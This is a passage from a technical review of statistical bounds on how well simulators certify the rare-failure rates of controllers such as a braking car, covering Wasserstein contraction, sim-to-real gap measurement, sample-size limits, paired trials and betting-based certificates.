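The coupling bound counts every pair of runs that separates as a possible collision, however small the difference. If the car's position after each step varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the error in the simulator's average position must be less than a millionth of a millimetre to keep ε below 2.8 × 10⁻⁷.

In practice, a car that has rolled a centimetre too far is rarely lost. The controller measures the gap again at the next step and brakes a little harder. A theorem in *Perturbations of Markov Chains* by Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz (2024) takes such corrections into account. They write about statistical algorithms that take many random steps, but the theorem applies to any process whose next state depends only on the present one. It has two conditions:

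- **Contraction:** if two copies of one process are a distance D apart, one step reduces the Wasserstein distance between them to at most (1 − κ)D.
- **Closeness:** from any state, the next steps of the two processes are at most e apart in Wasserstein distance.

Let D_n be the average distance between paired runs after n steps. The next step shrinks this distance and adds at most e, so D_(n+1) ≤ (1 − κ)D_n + e. If both runs start in the same state, it follows that:

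D_n ≤ e · min(n, 1/κ)

If each step removes 10% of the distance between the simulated and real runs and adds an error of 1 mm, the average distance never exceeds 10 mm. If the steps remove none of it, the upper limit on the average distance after 300 steps is 300 mm.

Rudolf and colleagues illustrate why this requires a distance that reflects the size of an error. In their example, a random process jumps between two points, and an approximate version places one of them slightly wrong. If that point is off by 1 mm, the long-run Wasserstein distance between the two processes is 0.5 mm. The total variation distance is one half, however small the error is.

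The average is still a poor basis for a bound on rare failures. The braking controller tolerates an average error of only 0.04 mm in the final gap, so with 10% contraction the average error per step would have to stay below 0.004 mm. The theorem also limits the distance at each step separately, so different pairs could be far apart at different times. This matters if a run can fail at any step, as when the obstacle is moving.

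A limit on the largest error again works much better. If contraction holds for every pair of runs and no step adds an error of more than e, every pair stays within e/κ at all times. With a margin of 0.5 m and 10% contraction, the simulator can be wrong by up to 5 cm at every step, and the bound on p_real is still 7.4 × 10⁻⁵. Without contraction, the limit is 1.7 mm per step.

The weak point is the assumption of contraction. In an ordinary stop, the controller can correct an error by braking harder or more gently. In an emergency, the brakes are already at full force, and two cars that begin full braking 1 m apart at the same speed stop 1 m apart. κ is then zero at best, and worse if the speeds differ. Near misses determine the bound, and most of them are probably emergencies of this kind. If full braking lasts 60 steps and differences neither shrink nor grow during that time, the permitted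 error falls from 5 cm to about 7 mm per step.

### Allowing for feedback through the slope of the cost

*SPiDR* handles feedback differently. It trains controllers in many simulators with randomly varied settings, and its main lemma is a Wasserstein version of the simulation lemma:

expected real cost ≤ expected simulated cost + L · γ/(1 − γ) · average Wasserstein error per step

L is the largest amount by which the real system's expected future cost changes per unit change in the state. If the controller corrects small displacements, L is small. If the only cost is 1 for a collision, the undiscounted future cost is the probability of a collision from the present state. This probability can change smoothly with the state even though the outcome jumps from 0 to 1, because random variation gives nearby states similar chances of a collision. The formula therefore avoids the infinite slope that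 makes the usual Wasserstein bound infinite. But L is set by the worst state, which is likely to be one just before a collision.

Both L and the Wasserstein error depend on the real system. *SPiDR* uses no real data in training, so it replaces them with a penalty based on how much its simulators' predictions of the next state differ, multiplied by a constant that the engineer chooses. This works if the real system resembles the simulated ones. If every simulator omits the delay in the brakes, the predictions don't differ because of it, and the penalty is too small. The resulting controllers satisfied their cost limits on two real robots, but those limits apply to the expected cost, not to rare failures.

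In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) let the controller estimate the real system's properties after deployment. Their bound adds L times the error of that estimate, and the error shrinks as real experience accumulates. They assume the real system lies within the range of the training simulators. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, their controller averaged a cost of 8.9, compared with 11.2 for *SPiDR* and 35.9 for ordinary training with varied simulators. However, the "deployment" environments in these tests were also simulations.

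### Measuring the one-step error on real robots

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure the error on hardware and then look for controllers that can withstand it. Their simulator is a very simple vehicle with a position, a heading, a forward speed and a turning rate. The procedure has three steps:

1. Send the robot to a random position, give it a random command and record how far its next state is from the model's prediction.
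2. Repeat this N times and take the largest error as the gap.
3. Add a random disturbance of up to this size to every step of the model, and test controllers in the disturbed model.

The guarantee assumes that the measurements are independent draws from one distribution. It follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three. After 600 measurements, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.5% of further ones will exceed the largest so far. To make the measurements nearly independent, Akella and colleagues ran each random command for a while, so that the next measurement began from a fairly random place.

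The method was tested on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech facility with small wheeled robots. On the Robotarium, 600 measurements gave a gap of 0.198, which combines errors in position and heading. The full set of 2,400 measurements was consistent with the guarantee. The 100 measurements on the four-legged robot support a guarantee of 97% instead of 99.5%.

They then tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot, until one succeeded in at least 99% of runs in the disturbed model, at 95% confidence. On hardware, the chosen controllers reached their goals without a collision in all 40 runs on the Robotarium and all 10 runs on the four-legged robot. This is encouraging, since nobody had tuned the controllers on the robots. The hardware runs alone support upper bounds on the failure rate of 7% for the Robotarium and 26% for the four-legged robot.

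The 99.5% is the probability that the error on one new step, drawn by the same random procedure, stays within the measured gap. It does not measure how often runs fail. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the gap, about 78% of 300-step runs contain at least one step that does. A controller also doesn't visit states at random, and steps near an obstacle may have larger errors than the steps typically measured.

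The 99% applies to whole runs of the disturbed model. It might not hold for the robot, even if every real error stayed within the gap. The disturbances in the model are independent, so they largely cancel out. In one dimension and without feedback, 300 random disturbances of up to 1 mm typically add up to about 10 mm. A constant error of 1 mm in one direction, which weak brakes can produce, adds up to 300 mm. Testing against the worst sequence of disturbances would account for such errors, but fewer controllers would pass.

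### Error limits that depend on the state

Sangeerth and colleagues fit a function that gives a separate error limit for each state and command, rather than a single gap for all states, so a controller needs to be cautious only where the model is poor. They published these stochastic simulation-gap functions in March 2026, using data from a detailed simulator instead of the real world.

They cover the range of possible states with a grid and run the simulator 1,000 times from each grid point with each command. They average the resulting next states and fit a function that lies above the difference between this average and the model's prediction. Two allowances complete the limit:

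- **Gaps in the grid:** they add the spacing of the grid multiplied by the largest slopes of the model, the simulator's average and the fitted function.
- **Sampling error:** they assume a limit on the variance of the simulator's output and apply Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average can stray far from its true value.

The slopes and the variance are also estimated from data, so the guarantee fails if those estimates are too low. As a precaution, Sangeerth and colleagues multiplied their variance estimates by about ten.

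In tests on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator, the new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from one starting state, compared with 44 with the earlier error function. The stated guarantee is 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for a pendulum in another simulator, PyBullet.

Each percentage is the stated probability that the error functions are valid, not a success rate per run. Valid error functions guarantee only that the average trajectory meets the requirement, and an average path can clear an obstacle even if one path in twenty hits it. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The 1,000 clean runs are more informative about collisions, since they support an upper bound of 0.3% on the collision rate for that starting state in that simulator.

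The stated probabilities also look too high. Chebyshev's inequality limits the error for one state and one command at a time. A guarantee for every grid point at once needs a correction for the number of points, just as choosing the best of 20 controllers does, and the proof doesn't include one. The error limits are also very large. For the TurtleBot they are about 11 cm in each direction per 0.01-second step, in which the robot can drive at most 1 cm. No controller could resist disturbances that large if they always pushed towards an obstacle, so the clean runs suggest that the simulator's actual deviations were much smaller.

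*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) fits the error function with a neural network. It also uses PyBullet in place of the real world, and both papers leave measurements on real systems to future work.

### Confidence that the deployed system matches the model

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) report the chance that a run succeeds separately from the confidence that the model covers the deployed system. They study systems in which a neural network estimates the state from camera images and a known controller acts on the estimate. The motion follows known equations, so only the estimates are uncertain.

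One method divides the possible states into tiles and collects the network's estimates for each tile. It calculates an exact binomial interval for the probability of each possible estimate. These intervals define an interval Markov decision process, a model that contains every system whose probabilities lie within them. A program called a model checker then finds 1 − β, the lowest probability of success over a whole run for any system in the model.

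The calculation follows errors through the closed loop. If the controller corrects a wrong estimate at the next step, the run can still count as a success. The method doesn't need to treat every deviation as fatal or assume contraction, but it requires a model small enough to check. In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates per tile, the guaranteed success rate was between 69% and 84%, depending on the starting point. In four sets of 1,000 runs under the same conditions, the agent always succeeded.

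Peper and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to check the model in a new environment. For each tile, they first treat all possible distributions of estimates as equally likely, then update this belief with estimates collected in the new environment and calculate the probability that the true distribution lies within the model's intervals. The median of these probabilities over all tiles is the conformance confidence, 1 − γ. The combined guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the deployed system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β.

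The two numbers pull in opposite directions. Wider intervals cover more environments, which raises the conformance confidence, but they also include worse systems, which lowers the guaranteed success rate. Smaller tiles had roughly the opposite effect:

| Width of a tile | Guaranteed success rate, 1 − β | Conformance confidence, 1 − γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6% | 46.4% |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 45.0% |
| 0.75 | 69.5% | 31.4% |
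| 0.5 | 99.98% | 40.6% |

The last success rate is well above the 69% to 84% reported for tiles of the same width in the main test, so the guarantee appears to depend heavily on details of the set-up.

The check separated the original environment, where the conformance confidence was 65% to 78%, from the ten altered ones, where it was zero. But the alterations were large. They shifted the estimated position of the target by at least 2.45 units, when the agent had to come within 2 units of it, and the actual success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not tell conclusively whether those environments lay outside the model. An engineer with a fairly good simulator would mostly face these smaller shifts.

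Using the median is also risky for safety. Peper and colleagues chose it because tiles with little data have very low confidence and would determine the minimum. But up to half the tiles can have zero confidence without affecting the median, and these may be the tiles closest to an obstacle. The theorem behind the combined guarantee requires confidence in the whole model. If the tiles were independent and each had a confidence of 99%, the confidence that all 576 conform would be 0.3%.

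A second test used the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The guaranteed success rate was 99.91%, but the reported starting states were already near the top, with the car at or close to its maximum speed. The method had difficulty with longer and more complicated motion because the models became too large or too pessimistic. Neither test used a physical robot.

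If an engineer treats the conformance confidence as a probability, the chance that the next run fails is at most β + γ. For the tiles of width 0.5, this bound is about 59%, almost all of it from γ. To certify the braking controller, β + γ would have to be at most 10⁻⁴, so the conformance confidence would have to be at least 99.99%. The highest value in the reported comparison was 78%, measured in the same environment that provided the model's data.

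## How many real runs it takes to know the discrepancy

The bounds so far assume the discrepancy is known. In practice an engineer must estimate it from real runs, and a valid bound must then allow for the sampling error of the estimate. For the braking controller, the discrepancy and this error must total less than 10⁻⁴. Even if its simulator is perfect, the engineer needs enough real runs to show that the discrepancy is that small.

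### The sampling error of each discrepancy

For MMD, Reeb and colleagues put the error at about √(ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the size of the smaller sample and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For total variation, *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021) bounds the error by √(S/4n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where S is the number of different records possible. The table applies these formulas at 95% confidence, assuming that the engineer knows the simulator's distribution exactly.

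| Discrepancy | Sampling error | With 1,000 real runs | Real runs for an error of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | √(ln(2/δ)/2n) | 0.043 | 1.8 × 10⁸ |
| MMD | √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.055 | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| Total variation, 2 possible records | √(S/4n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n) | 0.061 | 3.7 × 10⁸ |
| Total variation, 1,000 possible records | √(S/4n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n) | 0.54 | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |

The robust bound of Vincent and colleagues assumes a known limit on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. An engineer who wanted to measure that limit precisely enough would need well over a hundred million real runs. Estimating the HΔH-divergence takes even more data, about 90 billion unlabelled inputs from each setting, even for rules with a single cut-off. Fixing the network under test doesn't remove the problem because, as Stavropoulos notes, the number of samples needed still depends on the VC dimension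 of the class.

These numbers are so large because a discrepancy compares common events as well as rare ones. If half of all real runs take place in daylight, the proportion in a sample of 1,000 will typically be off by 1.6 percentage points, even when the simulator's proportion is exactly right. The proportion of collisions varies much less, because at a true rate of 10⁻⁵ a sample of 1,000 almost always contains none. If each run is recorded only as "collision" or "no collision", the general formula for total variation gives an error of 0.061 for 1,000 runs. If none of those runs had a collision, counting collisions directly gives an upper bound of 0.003 on the collision rate.

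For the final gap again, with a standard deviation of 1 m, a sample of 1,000 real gaps typically lies about 4 cm in Wasserstein distance from the distribution that produced it. The braking controller tolerates only 0.04 mm, and getting that close would take about a billion runs. A guaranteed limit on the distance is harder to get than a typical value. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, quote a published limit for a single measured quantity, but its constants are so large that 1,000 runs guarantee only that the distance is below about 18 m.

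Estimating the discrepancy takes more runs when each run records more measurements. With d measurements per run, where d is above 2, the error in general shrinks only like n^(−1/d) as the number of runs n grows. Halving the error therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many runs, or about a thousand times as many for ten measurements. If each of the ten is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new run typically lies about 0.5 from the nearest of 1,000 earlier ones, so even two samples from the same distribution look far apart.

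### Why total variation has no usable upper limit

When records contain continuous measurements, no amount of real data is enough to give a useful upper limit on total variation. In *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, Hore and Barber (2026) study methods whose 95% upper limit is valid for every pair of distributions. They prove that if no exact record has a positive probability under both distributions, such a method must return 1, the largest possible value, at least 95% of the time. This holds for any sample size, even if each record is a single measurement and the simulator and the world are identical. A method that ignored the data and returned 1 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise would do just as well.

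A thousand real runs can't rule out a total variation distance of 1, even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose someone draws a trillion records from the simulator, and the world then produces each run by picking from that list at random. A thousand picks will almost certainly contain no repeats, so they look exactly like fresh simulated runs. But the simulator has zero probability of producing any record on the list again, so the total variation distance is 1.

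A lower limit on the discrepancy is much easier to estimate. An engineer can choose one event, such as "the road is wet", and compare its frequency in simulation and in real runs.

An engineer can also choose between simulators without knowing how good any of them is. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) points out that a finite sample can identify a nearly closest candidate in total variation even when nobody can estimate the distances themselves. A method that must pick one of the candidates cannot in general guarantee a distance below three times the smallest. The engineer would know that the chosen simulator is among the better ones, but not how far it is from reality, because the smallest distance is unknown.

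Hore and Barber address this by adding the same random noise to both sets of records before comparing them. The resulting "blurred" total variation does have a valid upper limit for any pair of distributions. That limit is the blurred distance between the two samples plus a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2 · (1/n + 1/m)), where m is the number of simulated runs.

The blurred distance also gives a failure bound if the engineer combines it with a safety margin. Suppose the noise changes each final gap by at most h. A real collision then has a blurred gap of at most h, and a simulated run can have one only if its original gap was at most 2h. Hence:

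p_real ≤ P_sim(gap at most 2h) + blurred total variation

With h = 25 cm, the first term is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, which leaves 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the second. But the sampling margin alone is 0.039 with 1,000 real runs, and reducing it to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ would take about 2.2 billion runs. Hore and Barber also prove that with many measurements and little noise, every valid upper limit is again close to 1, unless the records lie close to a low-dimensional space.

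### Two worlds that look alike

Without further assumptions, no method can use real runs much more efficiently than one based on discrepancies. A simple argument shows this by comparing two possible worlds with the same simulator. In the matching world, real runs follow the simulator's distribution exactly. In the flawed world, a share η of real runs always fails, and the rest follow the simulator's distribution.

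1. In the flawed world, n real runs include none of the failing share with probability (1 − η)ⁿ. In that case nothing distinguishes them from runs in the matching world.
2. Suppose a method reports a failure bound below η at least half the time in the matching world. In the flawed world, it then does so with probability at least ½(1 − η)ⁿ.
3. Every such report is wrong, because the failure rate in the flawed world is at least η. A method that is valid at 95% confidence can be wrong at most 5% of the time, so ½(1 − η)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or (1 − η)ⁿ ≤ 0.1.

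For n = 1,000, this requires η to be at least 0.0023. Direct counting gives an upper bound of 0.0030 on the failure rate after 1,000 real runs without a failure. Certifying a rate of 10⁻⁴ using η therefore takes at least 23,000 real runs, compared with 30,000 by direct counting. Adding simulations doesn't reduce the 23,000, because the simulator is the same in both worlds.

Even this small saving exists only because the method has to succeed just half the time. An engineer could get the same saving by tossing a coin. On heads, the engineer reports the 90% bound from counting, which is 2.3/n after n clean runs, and on tails, the useless bound of 1. This method is wrong at most 10% of the time on heads and never on tails, so it is valid at 95% overall. A method that reports a bound below η every time in the matching world must satisfy (1 − η)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which is the rule of three again.

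The limit applies to any bound that estimates its discrepancy from the real runs alone, whether it uses MMD, Wasserstein distance or a likelihood ratio. This is because a valid upper bound on the discrepancy would give a valid upper bound on the failure rate, and the argument covers every method of bounding the failure rate.

The flawed world is realistic for failures that come without warning, such as a burst brake line. Other failures, such as late braking, often come with near misses that would warn the engineer, but a method that extrapolates from near misses to collisions assumes that both have the same causes.

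Hore and Barber's theorem is the closest published result to this argument. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation also compare worlds that look alike, but they assume the real data have no labels. The limit here holds even when the outcome of every real run is known.

The gap that Akella and colleagues measured has the same limit. After 1,000 measurements, up to 0.3% of new errors could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. It is also only a lower bound on the largest possible error, and more measurements can raise it but not lower it.

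### Assumptions that escape the limit

To do better, an engineer has to rule out the flawed world with knowledge from outside the n runs. An engineer can do this in several ways, each of which needs its own evidence.

If p_sim is 10⁻⁵ and η is 0.0023, collisions are about 230 times as likely in the flawed world as in the simulator. Capping the likelihood ratio at 5 excludes this world and gives a bound without any real runs. To justify the cap, the engineer would need road surveys and an argument that the simulator produces every type of failure at least a fifth as often as it happens on real roads.

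Sometimes an engineer can calculate the ratio exactly. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, a safe controller is already in use, and both it and its proposed replacement choose actions at random with known probabilities. The physics is the same for both, so it cancels out of the ratio. For each step of a run, the new controller's probability of choosing the action taken is divided by the old controller's, and the ratio for the run is the product of these values. Weighting the old controller's real runs by their ratios gives an estimate for the new one before it has acted in the real world. Engineers use the simulator only to train the replacement.

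This removes the risk of testing a new controller but not the need for data. If the ratio can reach B and none of the n real runs contains a collision, the best bound the method could give on the new controller's collision rate is about 3B/n. With B = 5, certifying a rate of at most 10⁻⁴ would take 150,000 runs of the old controller. The two controllers must also be very similar, because a ratio of 1.01 at each of 300 steps multiplies to about 20.

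A physical limit on the simulator's error can exclude the flawed world. If no real run can end more than 0.5 m from its simulated partner, a car that stops 5 m short in simulation can't collide in reality. Measured runs alone can't justify such a limit. If 1,000 real runs all end within 0.5 m of their partners, up to 0.3% of further runs might not. Adding these exceptions gives a bound of about 3.1 × 10⁻³, slightly worse than the bound from counting.

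Slope limits like those of Sangeerth and colleagues extend the measurements to untested conditions, but the number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of variables. Six variables with ten grid values each make a million grid points, so at 1,000 runs per point, testing a single command would take a billion runs. On hardware, an engineer would have to test individual parts instead.

**Covariate shift with cheap recordings.** If the simulator gives the right outcomes for every starting condition, the engineer only has to learn how often each condition occurs. Recordings of ordinary traffic provide this without any test runs. A sample of 1,000 observations is far more useful here than in the cases above. With 1,000 recorded starts, the engineer could estimate the share of wet roads, 10% in the earlier example, to within about two percentage points. The estimated failure rate would then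 lie between 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, before allowing for sampling error in the simulation.

The recordings must also show that the simulator isn't missing any conditions. If about 30,000 recorded starts include no unfamiliar conditions, the rule of three bounds the share of such conditions at 10⁻⁴. The requirement allows only a smaller share, so more starts are needed, but a fleet can easily record them. The assumption about outcomes is still harder to justify. Brake measurements on wet, worn and icy surfaces would support it.

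### Paired trials

Other researchers avoid discrepancies between whole distributions and use simulation to sharpen an estimate that real trials keep valid. SureSim, the method of Badithela and colleagues from October 2025, applies a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference. The engineer runs the same trial on the robot and in a matched simulation, n times, and then many more trials in simulation only:

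estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs

The second average corrects the simulator's bias. If the simulator is wrong by the same amount in every trial, the correction is exact after a few pairs. The simulator can therefore be inaccurate as long as its errors are consistent.

Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They scanned about 120 real objects into the simulator and gave partial scores, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp with no further progress. Each test used 60 paired evaluations and a 90% confidence level. For the first policy in the table, each evaluation averaged real trials from five starting positions, so 60 pairs required 300 real runs.

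| Policy | Extra simulations | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Saving in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained on one task | up to 700 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, a general-purpose model, four starting positions | about 2,100 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier starting positions | about 2,100 | −0.05 | none |

The saving is modest. For the diffusion policy, the confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, and more simulation alone could not narrow it much further, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the 60 pairs. In the last row, dropping just one difficult starting position removed most of the variation that the simulator could predict, so the simulations added nothing.

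Rare failures are an extreme case of that last row. With 1,000 matched braking runs and no collision in either setting, every difference is zero, so an engineer can't estimate a correlation from them. The true mean difference could still be as large as about 3/n, because a real collision rate of one in a few hundred runs could have gone unseen. The bound becomes p_sim + 3 × 10⁻³, which is no better than the bound from counting real collisions alone.

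### Simulators that only place bets

Matched pairs take extra work because someone has to reproduce each real trial in the simulator. The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) doesn't need them. It tests each candidate value μ for the real failure rate with an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against μ before every real trial. If μ is correct, the bets are fair, so the gambler's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method excludes μ if the wealth reaches 20.

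The method uses a collection of simulators to set the size of each bet, relying more on those that have better predicted the real outcomes so far. Bad simulators lead to bad bets and wide intervals, but the guarantee holds for any collection, because only real outcomes change the gambler's wealth. It also holds at every point in the test series, so the engineer can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. In experiments with artificial data and real robot tests, Chen and Weng's intervals were 52% narrower on average than those of earlier methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

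Even perfect simulators can't produce such gains for a very safe system. Gamblers can't stake more than they own, so a run without a failure multiplies their wealth by at most 1/(1 − μ). Simulators can help the gambler find the best stake, but they can't raise this limit. After n clean runs, the wealth can reach 20 only if (1 − μ)ⁿ is at most 0.05. This is the rule of three again, and 1,000 clean runs still give a bound of 3 × 10⁻³.

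### Quantile curves of simulator fidelity

Lin and colleagues ask how the simulator's error varies from one situation to another. Their main example is a survey in which language models imitate human respondents. Each of 235 questions is a scenario, and answers are converted to a scale from −1 to 1. The discrepancy for a question is the squared difference between the average human answer and the average simulated one.

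For each of 235 questions, Lin and colleagues used the answers of up to 500 people to calculate a confidence interval for the true human average. They then found the largest discrepancy consistent with each interval and sorted the results into a quantile curve. The curve shows, for example, a discrepancy that 80% of new questions should not exceed. They prove that it is valid for any simulator, provided that the scenarios (here, the questions) are independent draws from the population of interest. They acknowledge that a curated survey doesn't quite satisfy this condition.

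The comparison covered four language models released in 2024 and 2025, with 200 simulated answers per question. GPT-4o had the most stable curve. All four models did better than random answers on more than 80% of the questions, but each had a few very large errors. The curve shows this pattern, which an average would hide, so it is useful for deciding where a simulator needs work.

The method gives little information about the worst scenarios. With 235 questions, a discrepancy read off the curve at the 80% level is guaranteed to hold for only about 69.5% of new questions, and above 89.4% the curve gives no information. In another test, Lin and colleagues built the curves from 200 questions and used them to predict intervals for the human averages on the other 35. At a target of 50%, the intervals covered 83% to 91% of the averages but were about half as wide as the whole scale, and at targets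 of 80% and above they spanned all of it.

For the braking controller, a scenario would be one set of starting conditions, and the discrepancy would be a difference in collision rates. With m scenarios, the guarantee falls short of its nominal level by at least √(ln(6/δ)/2m), so reducing the shortfall to 10⁻⁴ at δ = 0.05 would take about 240 million scenarios. Each scenario would need several real runs, because a single run per scenario can't distinguish a car that collides half the time under all conditions from one that always collides under half of them and never under the rest.

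Lin and colleagues could use this design because survey answers are plentiful. Their 235 questions used more than 100,000 human answers. If the same number of real braking runs produced no collisions, counting alone would give an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ on the failure rate.
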